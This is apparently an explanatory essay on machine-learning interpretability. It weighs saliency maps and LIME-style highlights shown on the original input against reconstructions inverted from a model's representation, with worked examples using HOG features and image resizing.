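# Should explanations show a model's lossy view of an input or the input itself?

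## What an explanation of a single input can show

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "greyhound". A language model takes text and returns a likely next word. People who build, use or audit such models often want to know why a particular input led to a particular output, and researchers in the field called explainability or interpretability have built many tools to answer that question. The tools use very different mathematics, but most produce something for a person to look at, such as the photograph with some regions coloured in or a blurry picture computed from the model's internal numbers. Researchers disagree about what the person should be shown.

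The *input* is whatever goes into the model, such as a grid of pixel values for a photograph or a string of characters for text. The model processes it in a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new array of numbers. Any such array is a *representation* of the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, write the representation as a function Φ(x) of the image x. This is useful because a function can take the same value for two different images. The *output* is what comes out of the last layer, for instance a score for each of a thousand labels.

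A *saliency map* scores each part of the input by how much it matters to the output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains one of the earliest methods, which scores each pixel by its gradient, the rate at which the score for the chosen label would rise if the pixel's value increased slightly. The result is usually shown as a heatmap over the original photograph. A *reconstruction* is an input, or a description of one, that a procedure called a *decoder* produces from the representation alone. Since the representation may leave much about the input undetermined, the decoder fills the gaps with a *prior*, meaning its assumptions about how inputs usually look.

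*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with these highlights because highlighted punctuation alerts them to an error, but the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

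Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that an explanation is an approximation and so loses information itself. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is rather than whether it is faithful. Measuring the degree of faithfulness remains an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxy tests, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from these tests can vary by task or model.

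### Lost, merged or unused

A detail of an input, such as the number plate of a car in a street photograph, can fail to affect the output in three ways. The detail may never reach the model. It may reach the model but be lost because the model gives the same representation to inputs that differ only in that detail. Or it may survive in the representation but not affect the output.

Images routinely lose detail before they reach the model, because most services shrink large ones. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a page of developer documentation, describes how images sent to Claude models are shrunk until they meet limits on both edge length and the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches. On the standard tier, a 1920×1080 screenshot becomes 1456×819. A scanned page of 1075×1520 pixels is within the edge limit but has too many patches, so it shrinks to 924×1307.

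Whether the shrinking matters depends on how small the detail was. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, calculate that a car 20 pixels wide in an 8000×6000 drone photo reaches Claude about 6 pixels wide. They also tested whether seven current models could read five-character codes printed at different heights on plain grey backgrounds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1024 pixels wide, but it needed letters 12.0 pixels tall on one 8000 pixels wide. No model read any code correctly when the letters that reached it were less than half the height it needed.

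Vohra and Xu could check how much of this came from shrinking alone, because Claude has two resolution settings, and one keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other on the larger backgrounds. If shrinking were the only cause, the readable letter height should differ by the same factor between settings. On the largest background, it differed by a factor of 1.73 for one Claude model and 1.78 for the other. On the next largest, the factor was only about 1.55 for both, so something besides shrinking also affects which letters are readable.

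Shrinking an image usually leaves some trace of a detail, but Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed cases where it leaves none. Resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, using whole-number weights, so certain patterns of brightening and darkening cancel exactly. For one common method of halving an image, changing four neighbouring columns by 1, −3, 3 and −1 (or any multiple) has no effect on the result. In one pair of images, the first contains three marks and the second contains two. After resizing, the two are identical to the last bit, so no model can count the marks correctly in both. Natural photographs rarely have dimensions that allow this exact cancellation. The construction matters because the evidence is known to be missing. Ordinarily, as Cakiroglu and colleagues observe, a model that never received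 the evidence behaves just like one that received it and didn't use it.

Text loses less at this stage than people often suppose. A language model receives *tokens*, which are numbers standing for chunks of text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this to explain why models until recently could not count the r's in "strawberry", which never reached them as a sequence of letters. But the token numbers still determine the spelling, since a lookup table turns them back into characters. The loss comes from the tidying that some systems do before they split the text. *Morpheus* (Şakar, 2026), a study of Turkish tokenizers, lists several such steps, including lower-casing, accent stripping and collapsing repeated spaces. Byte-level byte-pair encoding, a widely used method that works on raw bytes, does none of this, and it reproduced every one of Şakar's test texts exactly, including code and emoji.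 *TokSuite* (2025) gives an example of lossy tidying in which a standard clean-up of Unicode characters turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "5²" and "52" become the same input.

Merging happens inside the model. Before neural networks became standard in computer vision, engineers designed representations by hand and deliberately made them merge inputs. The well-known HOG and SIFT representations record only how brightness changes from place to place, so they discard absolute brightness, as *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) explains. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes such features as "many-to-one functions" and traces to them a detector's mistaking a patch of sea for a car. The set of all inputs that share a representation is called its *preimage*.

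Trained networks merge inputs less cleanly. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for pairs of photographs that look plainly different to a person but get almost the same vector from CLIP, an image encoder that many larger models have used as their front end. It kept pairs whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means they point in the same direction) but whose vectors from a different encoder, DINOv2, had a similarity below 0.6. Whether "almost the same" is close enough is debatable, since Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that if two inputs reach a model with any difference at all, some later computation could tell them apart. People therefore often use a looser sense of preimage that includes every input whose representation lies within a chosen distance of a given one. Mahendran and Vedaldi use this looser sense when they print five visibly different pictures, all recovered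 from one 1,000-number representation near the end of a classifier, and call them "practically equivalent" for the model.

The remaining possibility is that the detail survives in the representation but doesn't affect the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. We can therefore distinguish *retained information*, which someone could in principle recover from a representation, from *used information*, the part of it that affects the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found a gap between the two in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, where they could read correct letter counts from the representations of small language models that went on to answer wrongly. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes something similar for visual detail.

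Some errors are hard to assign to a single category. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) placed test images on larger white canvases, which left the original pixels unchanged but gave the model many more patches to process. Accuracy fell by up to about 10%. When they padded the images in one direction only, which adds fewer patches but makes a long, thin picture, it fell by 5 to 18%. They attribute this drop to the unusual shape, which disrupts how models encode position. In such cases, a detail may reach the model intact but have less effect on the answer because of the blank space around it.

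### Two patches and a mean

A small example shows what each kind of explanation does with a merged detail. The input is three numbers: the brightness *a* of a left patch, the brightness *b* of a right patch (both between 0 and 1), and a hue *h* that the patches share. The model computes only the mean brightness, *r* = (*a* + *b*)/2, which is both its representation of the input and its score for "bright". If the left patch is 0.8, the right patch is 0.4, and both are orange, the mean is 0.6.

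Any input with *a* + *b* = 1.2 gives the same 0.6. The pair (0.6, 0.6) does, and so does (1.0, 0.2), in orange or blue or any other hue. The preimage is this whole family. Two things have dropped out of the representation: the hue, and the difference between the patches, which a person looking at the input would see as an edge down the middle. (A resizing program that averaged neighbouring pixels would remove the edge by the same arithmetic before the model started.)

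A saliency map can show the gradient of the score. Raising *a* by 0.1 raises the score by 0.05, raising *b* by 0.1 does the same, and changing the hue does nothing, so the gradient is (0.5, 0.5, 0). These numbers are correct, and a reader can work out from them that the edge is irrelevant, because brightening the left patch by 0.1 and darkening the right by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged. But the heatmap colours both patches equally and lies on top of the original picture, where the edge is still visible. A different model, whose score is the difference *a* − *b*, responds only to the edge, and its gradient is (1, −1, 0). Some heatmaps show only the size of each value and not its sign, and after rescaling, these look the same for both models. Drawing positive and negative values in different colours would distinguish the two.

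A reconstruction starts from the 0.6. Suppose the decoder returns two equal grey patches, each of brightness 0.6, without the original's edge or orange colour. This is only one member of the preimage, and the representation fits blue patches equally well. The decoders in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* learn to return a weighted average of all the natural images that could have produced the representation. If every pair that fits is equally likely, that average is (0.6, 0.6). If the decoder had learned from pictures lit from the left, in which the left patch is always 0.4 brighter than the right, it would have returned (0.8, 0.4). This matches the original brightnesses, including the edge, even though the representation has no trace of an edge. When a decoder instead searches for a matching input step by step, the starting point, the built-in preferences and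 the path of the search determine which member it returns, according to *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026).

A *simplified input* is a version of the input with as much removed as possible while the output stays nearly the same. We can see how it differs from a reconstruction by adding a last step to the model that prints the label "bright" whenever the mean is above 0.3. Blacking out the right patch lowers the mean to 0.4, which keeps the label, but blacking out the left patch lowers it to 0.2, which changes the label. The left patch alone is therefore enough to preserve the label, but not to keep the score close to its original 0.6.

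| Patches (left, right) | Mean | Label | What the picture is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | bright | the original |
| 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | bright | a reconstruction, no edge |
| 1.0, 0.2 | 0.6 | bright | another member of the preimage, sharper edge |
| 0.8, 0 | 0.4 | bright | a simplified input for the label |

The last row lies outside the preimage. A reconstruction aims to keep the representation fixed, while a simplified input keeps only the output fixed. The label here does not depend on whether the mean is 0.6 or 0.4.

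### The question and three answers

An explanation of why a model gave a particular output on an input could show any of three things. The first is the input itself, as a person would ordinarily see it, with or without a saliency map on top. In the example, this is the orange patches with their edge. The second is a reconstruction, which leaves out what the representation does not hold and uses the decoder's prior to fill in the rest. The third is a simplified input, which keeps only what the output depends on, even where the representation holds more.

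## The case for showing the input itself

People who favour showing the input usually concede that a model computes with numbers nobody could read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) builds on that concession to introduce an explanation method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It distinguishes the *features* a model uses from an *interpretable representation*, which describes the input in units a person understands. The model never computes the interpretable representation, which exists only for the reader. For a text, the units are words, even if the model works with long lists of numbers derived from them. For a photograph, they are *superpixels*, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike.

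To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of copies of the input, each with a random selection of words removed or superpixels greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the model's score for a copy by adding up one weight for each word or superpixel the copy kept. It chooses the weights *w* that minimise the total of π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *w*·*z*′)² over all the copies, where *f*(*z*) is the model's score for a copy *z*, *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words or superpixels the copy kept, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. People can't easily take in hundreds of weights, so LIME limits the formula to a fixed number of words or superpixels, such as ten.

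In the two-patch example, the score is the mean of a left patch of 0.8 and a right patch of 0.4. If masking turns a patch black, the four possible copies score 0.6 (neither patch masked), 0.4 (right masked), 0.2 (left masked) and 0 (both masked). Weights of 0.4 for the left patch and 0.2 for the right fit all four scores exactly.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "electric guitar" with probability 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. For each label, they displayed the superpixels with positive weights and greyed out the rest. The guitar was acoustic, but they thought the mistake was reasonable because the picture for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard.

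They also describe two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels will explain why, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well, although LIME can measure how bad the fit is and report that to the user. By default, LIME divides images into superpixels with the Quick-Shift algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) calls this segmentation step crucial, since LIME can only test the regions it produces.

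### From scores to a picture

LIME needs only the model's outputs, but many other methods use the model's internal calculations, which is usually much faster. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced one of these, the gradient map, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started from linear models, where each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of that weight is a natural measure of the pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but very close to any one image it is approximately linear, with the gradient as its weights. To make the map, they took the absolute value of the gradient, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

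This leaves one positive number per pixel. If the map is bright over a dog's brown ear, a viewer may conclude that the model responded to the ear's colour or shape. But the viewer gets the colour and shape from the photograph underneath, since the number at each pixel encodes neither.

Raw gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply when the image changes imperceptibly, so they averaged the maps from about 50 noisy copies of the image. They also had to decide how to display the maps, because a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and the map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps those values.

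Fong and Vedaldi (2017) also object, in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, that a linear model's gradient is the same for every image, so it can't explain one image in particular. In the two-patch example, the gradient is always 0.5 for each patch's brightness and 0 for their shared hue. Multiplying the gradient by the input avoids this problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret the product as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. For the two patches, it gives 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to the score of 0.6.

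But the multiplication puts part of the original picture back into the map. A map with 0.4 on the left and 0.2 on the right has an edge down the middle, although this model's representation contains no edge. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a sharp black-and-white boundary in a photograph can likewise produce a sharp line in the map. They add that a pixel encoded as zero always scores zero, so if black is zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model recognises the ball correctly.

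The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) goes further by using the product as a soft window, so that the photograph shows through where the scores are high. The problem also affects other formulas. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that if the model is smooth enough, any method meeting three common requirements gives gradient times input plus a remainder.

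*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser scale. It starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of *feature maps*. Each map is a small grid showing where a learned pattern appears. For each map, Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the label's score depends on the value at each grid position, then averages the results to get a weight. It adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. For the network VGG, this gives a 14×14 grid, which the software enlarges and lays over the photograph.

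If the photograph is 224 pixels square, each of the 196 values covers a block of 16×16 pixels. The smooth glow of a typical Grad-CAM picture therefore comes from enlarging the map, and any detail visible inside the glow comes from the photograph. The picture no longer shows evidence against the label. It also doesn't show how strong the evidence is overall, because the usual recipe in *Saliency Maps* rescales every map to run from 0 to 1.

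Fong and Vedaldi's method learns a mask instead of calculating scores. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (blur it heavily) and 1 (leave it alone). A 300-step search starts from a small circle in the centre and looks for the smallest blurred area that makes the label's score collapse. Without further constraints, the search can lower the score by tricking the network. One mask put swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network stopped recognising the cup even though it was still plainly visible. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn the mask on a 28×28 grid, enlarge and smooth it, penalise abrupt changes and shift it slightly at random. These constraints make the finished masks rounded blobs, so their outlines shouldn't be read as the outline of what the model responded to.

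Drawing the scores can also hide some of them. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, studied a photograph that a network had labelled "fireboat". When they made each pixel's brightness proportional to its score, only about 500 pixels were visible, and these held 7.7% of the total score. Across 63 images, showing 80% of the total would take around 150,000 pixels out of a million. Capping the top 1% of scores made far more of the map visible but made all the capped pixels look equally important.

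### Four arguments for the original

*The input is the one part of the explanation known to be accurate.* Importance scores are estimates, and a reconstruction includes details the decoder filled in, but the photograph is the input itself. However, a service may shrink the photograph before the model receives it, so showing the resized copy avoids displaying detail that never reached the model.

A harder problem is that an accurate photograph doesn't make the scores drawn on it accurate. A poor map of those scores still looks like a detailed finding when it is laid over a sharp photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend keeping the map visibly separate from the photograph, either by letting the user switch the colours off or by drawing only the outlines of important regions. This also lets people inspect the raw image when they want to check the map or form a fresh opinion.

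*A user can spot a model's mistake only by comparing its output with the real input.* Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The doctor knows the patient and the disease, and so can judge whether to trust the prediction. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case in which a clinician has to find out whether a model detected a real lesion or a flaw in the scan. A reconstruction alone would be a poor guide, because if the model had discarded the lesion, the reconstruction would lack it too, and the output "healthy" would seem to match the reconstruction.

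"Only" is too strong, since a biopsy can also expose a wrong diagnosis. The comparison also depends on the user being able to do the task. Selvaraju and colleagues note that where AI is much stronger than people, as in chess or Go, explanations serve to teach the person rather than to catch errors. And comparing input with output shows that a model is wrong, not why, and may not reveal a model that is right for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues say that looking at raw data isn't enough, and mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number happened to predict the diagnosis. Someone could read the records and the predictions for a long time without noticing this.

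So this argument supports showing the original, but it doesn't rule out showing other things with it. If a reconstruction appeared next to the original, readers could make the same check and also get some idea of what the model had lost.

*Users who see the input itself don't have to trust a decoder, as they would with a reconstruction.* Fong and Vedaldi emphasize that their masks edit the image directly, so anyone with access to the model can test a claim about importance by repeating the edit. They tested a rival heatmap that had highlighted the back bumper in a photograph of a truck. When they applied their edit to a box around the bumper, the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850. When they applied it to a box chosen from their own mask, the score fell sharply.

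But the claim isn't literally true of several methods that display the raw input. LIME's weighted sum is a second model, and its superpixels come from a separate algorithm. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, add up pixel scores over image segments because they found the totals more reliable than the individual scores. The segments follow edges in the photograph, so when XRAI highlights a whole bird, the outline comes from those edges rather than from the network. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, use a small neural network to generate the mask.

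A narrower version of the argument still holds. In all these methods, the helper decides which parts of the input to show or colour in, but the pixels come from the original. The helper can direct attention to the wrong place, but it can't put a dog into a photograph that has none, whereas a decoder with a strong enough prior might.

*People who contest a decision refer to the real object.* Suppose an insurer's model rejects a claim for a damaged car door based on a photograph. The claimant will point to the dent near the handle. The photograph existed before the model processed it, and the claimant, the insurer and a judge can all look at it. A reconstruction depends on the insurer's model and the choice of decoder, so it would be an odd thing to argue over by itself.

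Showing the claimant the original photograph works well when the dispute is about whether the decision was correct, but less well when it is about the model's reasons. If the claimant suspects that the model marked the claim down because of the run-down street behind the car, the photograph can't settle the matter, because it shows the street whether or not the street affected the decision. If shrinking the image removed the dent before the model received it, showing only the original can even hide the claimant's best ground for complaint. The claimant would want to see the shrunken version beside the original.

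### Where, but not what

The main objection to heatmaps is that they show where the important parts of an input are, but not what the model found there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that attribution methods indicate which features matter without revealing how the model represents or uses them, though it still recommends them for triage, debugging and a first audit. Selvaraju and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Their method easily finds the cat in a photograph labelled "tiger cat", but the map is too coarse to show why the network chose that label over another kind of cat. For the guitar photograph, LIME returned a set of superpixels, and Ribeiro and colleagues looked at them and supplied the word "fretboard". The network might have used the strings, the wood grain or the angle of the neck.

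A map can also fail to show how the parts work together. Suppose one model fires if a picture contains a wheel *and* a window, and another fires if it contains a wheel *or* a window. For a picture with both, a linear fit that counts all four combinations of present and absent equally gives each part a weight of 0.5 in either model, so the two maps are identical. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on artificial data built from logical rules like these. Every method they analysed missed some of the information needed for the classification in at least some scenarios.

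Defenders have two replies. One is to draw *contrastive* maps, which explain why the model chose one label over another. Smilkov and colleagues make a map for each of two labels, put both on the same scale and subtract one from the other, so that red marks pixels favouring one label and blue marks pixels favouring the other. If a map of "tiger cat" against "Egyptian cat" lit up only the stripes, it would reveal a good deal about what separated the two. The other reply, from Selvaraju and colleagues, is to multiply the Grad-CAM map by a finer one. The result highlights the stripes, ears and eyes, but *Saliency Maps* reports that this combined method later failed a check of whether its pictures depend on the model and its training data.

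Unlike a reconstruction, a saliency map can be different for each label. Selvaraju and colleagues object that images made by inverting a representation show the model in general and not its prediction for a specific input. That is unfair to Mahendran and Vedaldi, who start from the representation of one particular photograph, but their reconstruction would be the same whether the question was about the guitar or the Labrador.

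The other reply is to score concepts as well as pixels. For the sepia example, a researcher could collect photographs with and without the tone, find the direction in the model's representation that separates the two groups, and measure how much the "retro" score rises along it. This would give a score for a property that no region of the image contains. Grad-CAM already calculates a weight for each feature map, but combines the weighted maps into one. Keeping them separate would give a score for each learned pattern, if someone could work out what the patterns were. Nishankar and colleagues describe another variant, which converts importance scores into spatial frequencies to show whether fine texture or broad shape mattered.

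Concept scores supply some of the missing "what", but they cover only the concepts someone thought to test, and a researcher has to get them from the model's representation. A defender of raw inputs who relies on these scores has accepted that the input and a heatmap aren't enough.

### Better scores for newer models

Much of the work since 2025 keeps the form of the explanation and tries to make the scores more trustworthy. One reason is that Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, but many image models are now *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them. Nishankar and colleagues ran 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of transformers. On one called EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel landed on the object less often than a randomly placed point would.

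Some methods start with the output score and divide it among the parts of each layer in turn, back to the pixels, so that the shares should always add up to the score. (The values 0.4 and 0.2 in the two-patch example do this.) Nishankar and colleagues also found that when they extended an existing method of this type to five newer architectures, the shares either collapsed to zero or grew to several times the proper total. Nobody would notice this failure by looking at the pictures, because they still highlighted the right object.

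Their own method, HiLRP, breaks these networks down into four basic kinds of operation and gives each a rule that preserves the total. On EfficientViT, HiLRP's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object 97% of the time, compared with 55% for competing methods. A correct total doesn't guarantee a correct division, since 0.1 and 0.5 also add up to 0.6. They therefore also compared the scores with the average effect of adding each image segment to many combinations of the others.

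*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) produces sharper pixel maps for vision transformers, whose maps often show a grid left by the patches. The method discards the part of the gradient that reflects how the model's internal weighting shifts with the input, averages the rest over small rotations, shifts and added noise, and multiplies the result by the image. The grid disappears and the animals in the images appear in fine detail. The paper acknowledges that the grid-like components contribute to the model's behaviour, but removes them because they vary little between images and so explain little about any single prediction. That is sensible for a reader who wants to know about one photograph, but the map then leaves out part of what influences the model.

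Learned scores are developing too. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which is mainly about language models, includes a trial on a photograph of a dog and a cat. The method ranks the photograph's 196 patches by importance to the dog label, keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces each of the others with its average colour. When only a few patches are kept, the picture is close to a simplified input.

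Critics often point out that a tiny change to an image can produce a very different heatmap, and some of this instability may come from the model. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that tests of this kind largely ignore whether the model's output changed as well. If it did, a different map may be correct, and the instability is in the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) accordingly changes how the model is trained, combining adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading inputs, with smoothing of the feature maps. This helps developers who can still choose which model to release, but not someone who needs an explanation of a decision that an existing model has already made.

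## The case for showing a reconstruction from the representation

Even an accurate heatmap can leave an error seeming inexplicable. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) describe a detector that found a car in a photograph of the sea. A heatmap could only have highlighted a patch of water, which looks nothing like a car. They turned the numbers the detector had computed from that patch back into a picture, which does look like a car.

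The numbers were HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) features. HOG divides an image into small square cells and records, for each cell, how strongly the brightness changes in each of a fixed set of directions. It then rescales the values across neighbouring cells, so a faint edge can have much the same numbers as a strong one. The detector multiplied these features by learned weights and summed the results.

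Because of the rescaling, a reconstruction can also show things a person can't see in the original. One photograph in *HOGgles* shows a man in a dark room. When Vondrick and colleagues inverted its HOG features, the wall behind him appeared, along with a lamp post and a chair. If a detector had responded to the chair, a heatmap over the photograph would have highlighted a dark area that looked empty.

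### How the inversion works

Many images have the same HOG features, so no formula can recover the original. Vondrick and colleagues use a method called paired dictionary learning. They start with about a million image patches and calculate the HOG features of each. From these they learn two matching lists of about a thousand entries. Each entry in the first list is a small piece of image, such as a slanted edge, and the matching entry in the second list is its HOG pattern.

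The learning procedure chooses the entries so that the same weights work for both lists. If a patch is roughly 0.7 of image entry 12 plus 0.3 of image entry 40, its features should be roughly 0.7 of HOG entry 12 plus 0.3 of HOG entry 40.

To invert a new set of features *y*, the method looks for weights *α* that make ‖*Vα* − *y*‖² small, where *V* contains the HOG entries. It limits the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It then applies the same weights to the image entries *U* to produce the picture *Uα*. The inversion takes less than two seconds. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) add that the dictionaries only cover blocks of 5×5 cells. For anything larger, the method inverts overlapping blocks and averages the results.

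They compared this with simpler methods, including ridge regression, which returns the statistically most likely image. HOG features barely change when an edge moves slightly within its cell, so the most likely image averages over all those small shifts and comes out blurred.

### What people could recognise

Vondrick and colleagues then tested whether people could tell what the pictures showed. They took 2,000 image windows, each containing an object from one of 20 categories, and asked online workers to name the object from the inverted features alone. Three workers who had passed a training course and a qualifying test judged each window. Other workers saw the standard HOG diagram instead, which draws the edge directions in each cell as small white strokes on black.

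| What people saw | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| Paired-dictionary inversion | 38.3% |
| Inversion by direct search | 35.5% |
| Average of similar-scoring windows | 28.2% |
| Ridge regression | 25.8% |
| HOG diagram, seen by computer vision PhD students | 23.3% |
| HOG diagram, seen by online workers | 19.1% |
| Guessing at random | 5% |

The best inversions doubled the workers' accuracy, but the workers still got most objects wrong. Accuracy varied a lot by category. With the paired-dictionary inversions, workers recognised 67.6% of people but only 9.1% of potted plants. They did better on bicycles with the old diagram (40.5% against 30.7%), probably because wheels produce a distinctive ring of strokes.

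A picture can be easy to recognise without being faithful. A method that added typical car parts to any vague outline would also help people name cars. But there is some evidence that these inversions reflect what HOG retains. Across the 20 categories, the workers' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the performance of a leading HOG-based detector, so objects that people struggled to name from the inversions tended to be hard for the detector too. Similarity to the original photograph was a poor guide to what people could recognise. The method that averaged similar windows came closest to the original pixels, but workers named far fewer objects from its pictures.

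In a second study, Vondrick and colleagues had people do the detector's job. They collected around 5,000 windows per category, about a fifth of which contained the object. For each window, 25 people looked at the HOG inversion and said whether the object was there, and the average of their answers became the window's score. These scores ranked the windows about as well as the detector did. Participants tied with the detector on cars, did slightly better on chairs and clearly better on cats, and were slightly worse at detecting people. Vondrick and colleagues suspect this last result reflects how readily humans see human figures in abstract drawings. For chairs only, the researchers also showed participants the original patches, and participants were almost perfect.

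All the windows came from the detector's top detections. The 2012 version of the paper warns that the study can therefore only show which detector is better, not how good either is overall. The selection also put the real detector at a disadvantage, since the windows without the object were ones it had wrongly detected as the object. Even with this advantage, people did no better than the detector on cars.

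Vondrick and colleagues take the gap between the two chair results as a measure of how much information HOG discards. But the participants saw pictures made from the features, so part of the gap may come from detail that the inversion failed to show. They have evidence that the inversion misses some detail, because a program that spent days adding random triangles to a picture, keeping only those that improved the match, recovered finer detail than the paired dictionaries did.

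### Errors that the features caused

The sea example was not an isolated case. Vondrick and colleagues inverted a set of the detector's most confident detections of people, chairs and cars, and asked readers to guess which were false alarms. All of them were false alarms, although every inversion looks like the object detected. In the original photographs, some of the "chairs" are buses and some of the "people" are cherries.

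Vondrick and colleagues conclude that "the features are to blame". The learning algorithm's output was reasonable given the features it received, so a better algorithm or more training photographs probably wouldn't remove these errors. This was useful because researchers at the time disagreed about whether to work on features, training data or learning algorithms. In the 2015 version of the paper, they pointed out that the recent advances in object recognition had come from richer features.

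The central argument for reconstructions is that an error that looks absurd in the input can be reasonable given the information the model kept. If a patch of sea and a car have exactly the same representation, everything the model computes from it is the same for both, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. If the representations are merely close, the model can distinguish them only if its later stages respond strongly to small differences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* applies similar reasoning to pairs of photographs with nearly identical CLIP vectors, and infers that at least one photograph in each pair is probably encoded ambiguously.

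The example of the sea and the car doesn't quite show that the features are to blame. The inversion shows that a person can't tell this patch of sea from a car after it has been converted to HOG features and back to an image, but a learning algorithm might still find a difference in the features that the picture doesn't show. It would also help to invert patches of sea that the detector correctly rejected. If those looked like cars too, the picture wouldn't explain why the detector accepted this one.

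The study with human detectors partly makes up for this. On cars, people who saw only the inversions did no better than the detector, which supports attributing its errors to the features. On cats, people beat the detector using images made from the same features, so the learning algorithm must also be partly responsible. The cause of the errors therefore has to be judged separately for each category.

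The argument still needs the original beside the reconstruction, since readers who look only at the inversions can't pick out the false alarms.

### Inverting any representation

The paired dictionaries need millions of examples and a new training run for each kind of feature. Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed a more general method that works for any representation whose gradient can be calculated. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to find the image *x* that minimises

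‖Φ(*x*) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + *λR*(*x*)

Here Φ₀ is the representation to be inverted and Φ(*x*) is the representation of the current attempt, so the first part measures how badly the two match. The second part, called the regulariser, penalises images that look unnatural, and *λ* sets its strength. The regulariser combines two penalties, one that keeps pixel values within a normal range and one that discourages large differences between neighbouring pixels.

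The two-patch example shows why both parts are needed. The model keeps only the mean brightness of a left patch *a* and a right patch *b*, which is 0.6. If the regulariser penalises the squared difference between the patches, the search minimises ((*a* + *b*)/2 − 0.6)² + *λ*(*a* − *b*)², leaving out the constant in the denominator. The first part is zero for every pair that adds up to 1.2, including the original (0.8, 0.4). Among those pairs, the second part is smallest when the patches are equal, so the search returns (0.6, 0.6), which has the mean kept by the model but no edge because of the penalty.

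Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on 100 photographs. They ran each reconstruction back through HOG and measured how far the result was from the target features, as a percentage of the typical distance between the features of two photographs. Their average error was 28%, against 66% for the paired dictionaries, though their search took about a minute per image. The 66% error is another reason for caution about the car in the sea, because the HOG features of a typical paired-dictionary picture differ noticeably from the ones it is supposed to represent.

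They also inverted every layer of a neural network closely modelled on AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, still look like photographs, although they get fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the layers after those are loose arrangements of parts. A photograph of one flamingo, for example, produces several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. The average error at the last layer was still only 8.5%. This error measures distance in the representation, so a low value means that the network represented a picture with several flamingos in nearly the same way as the original with one.

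### Training a decoder

The main alternative is to train a second network to turn representations back into images. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox train such a network on many photographs and their features to minimise the squared difference between its output and the true pixels. Training is slow, but each reconstruction then takes about 5 milliseconds.

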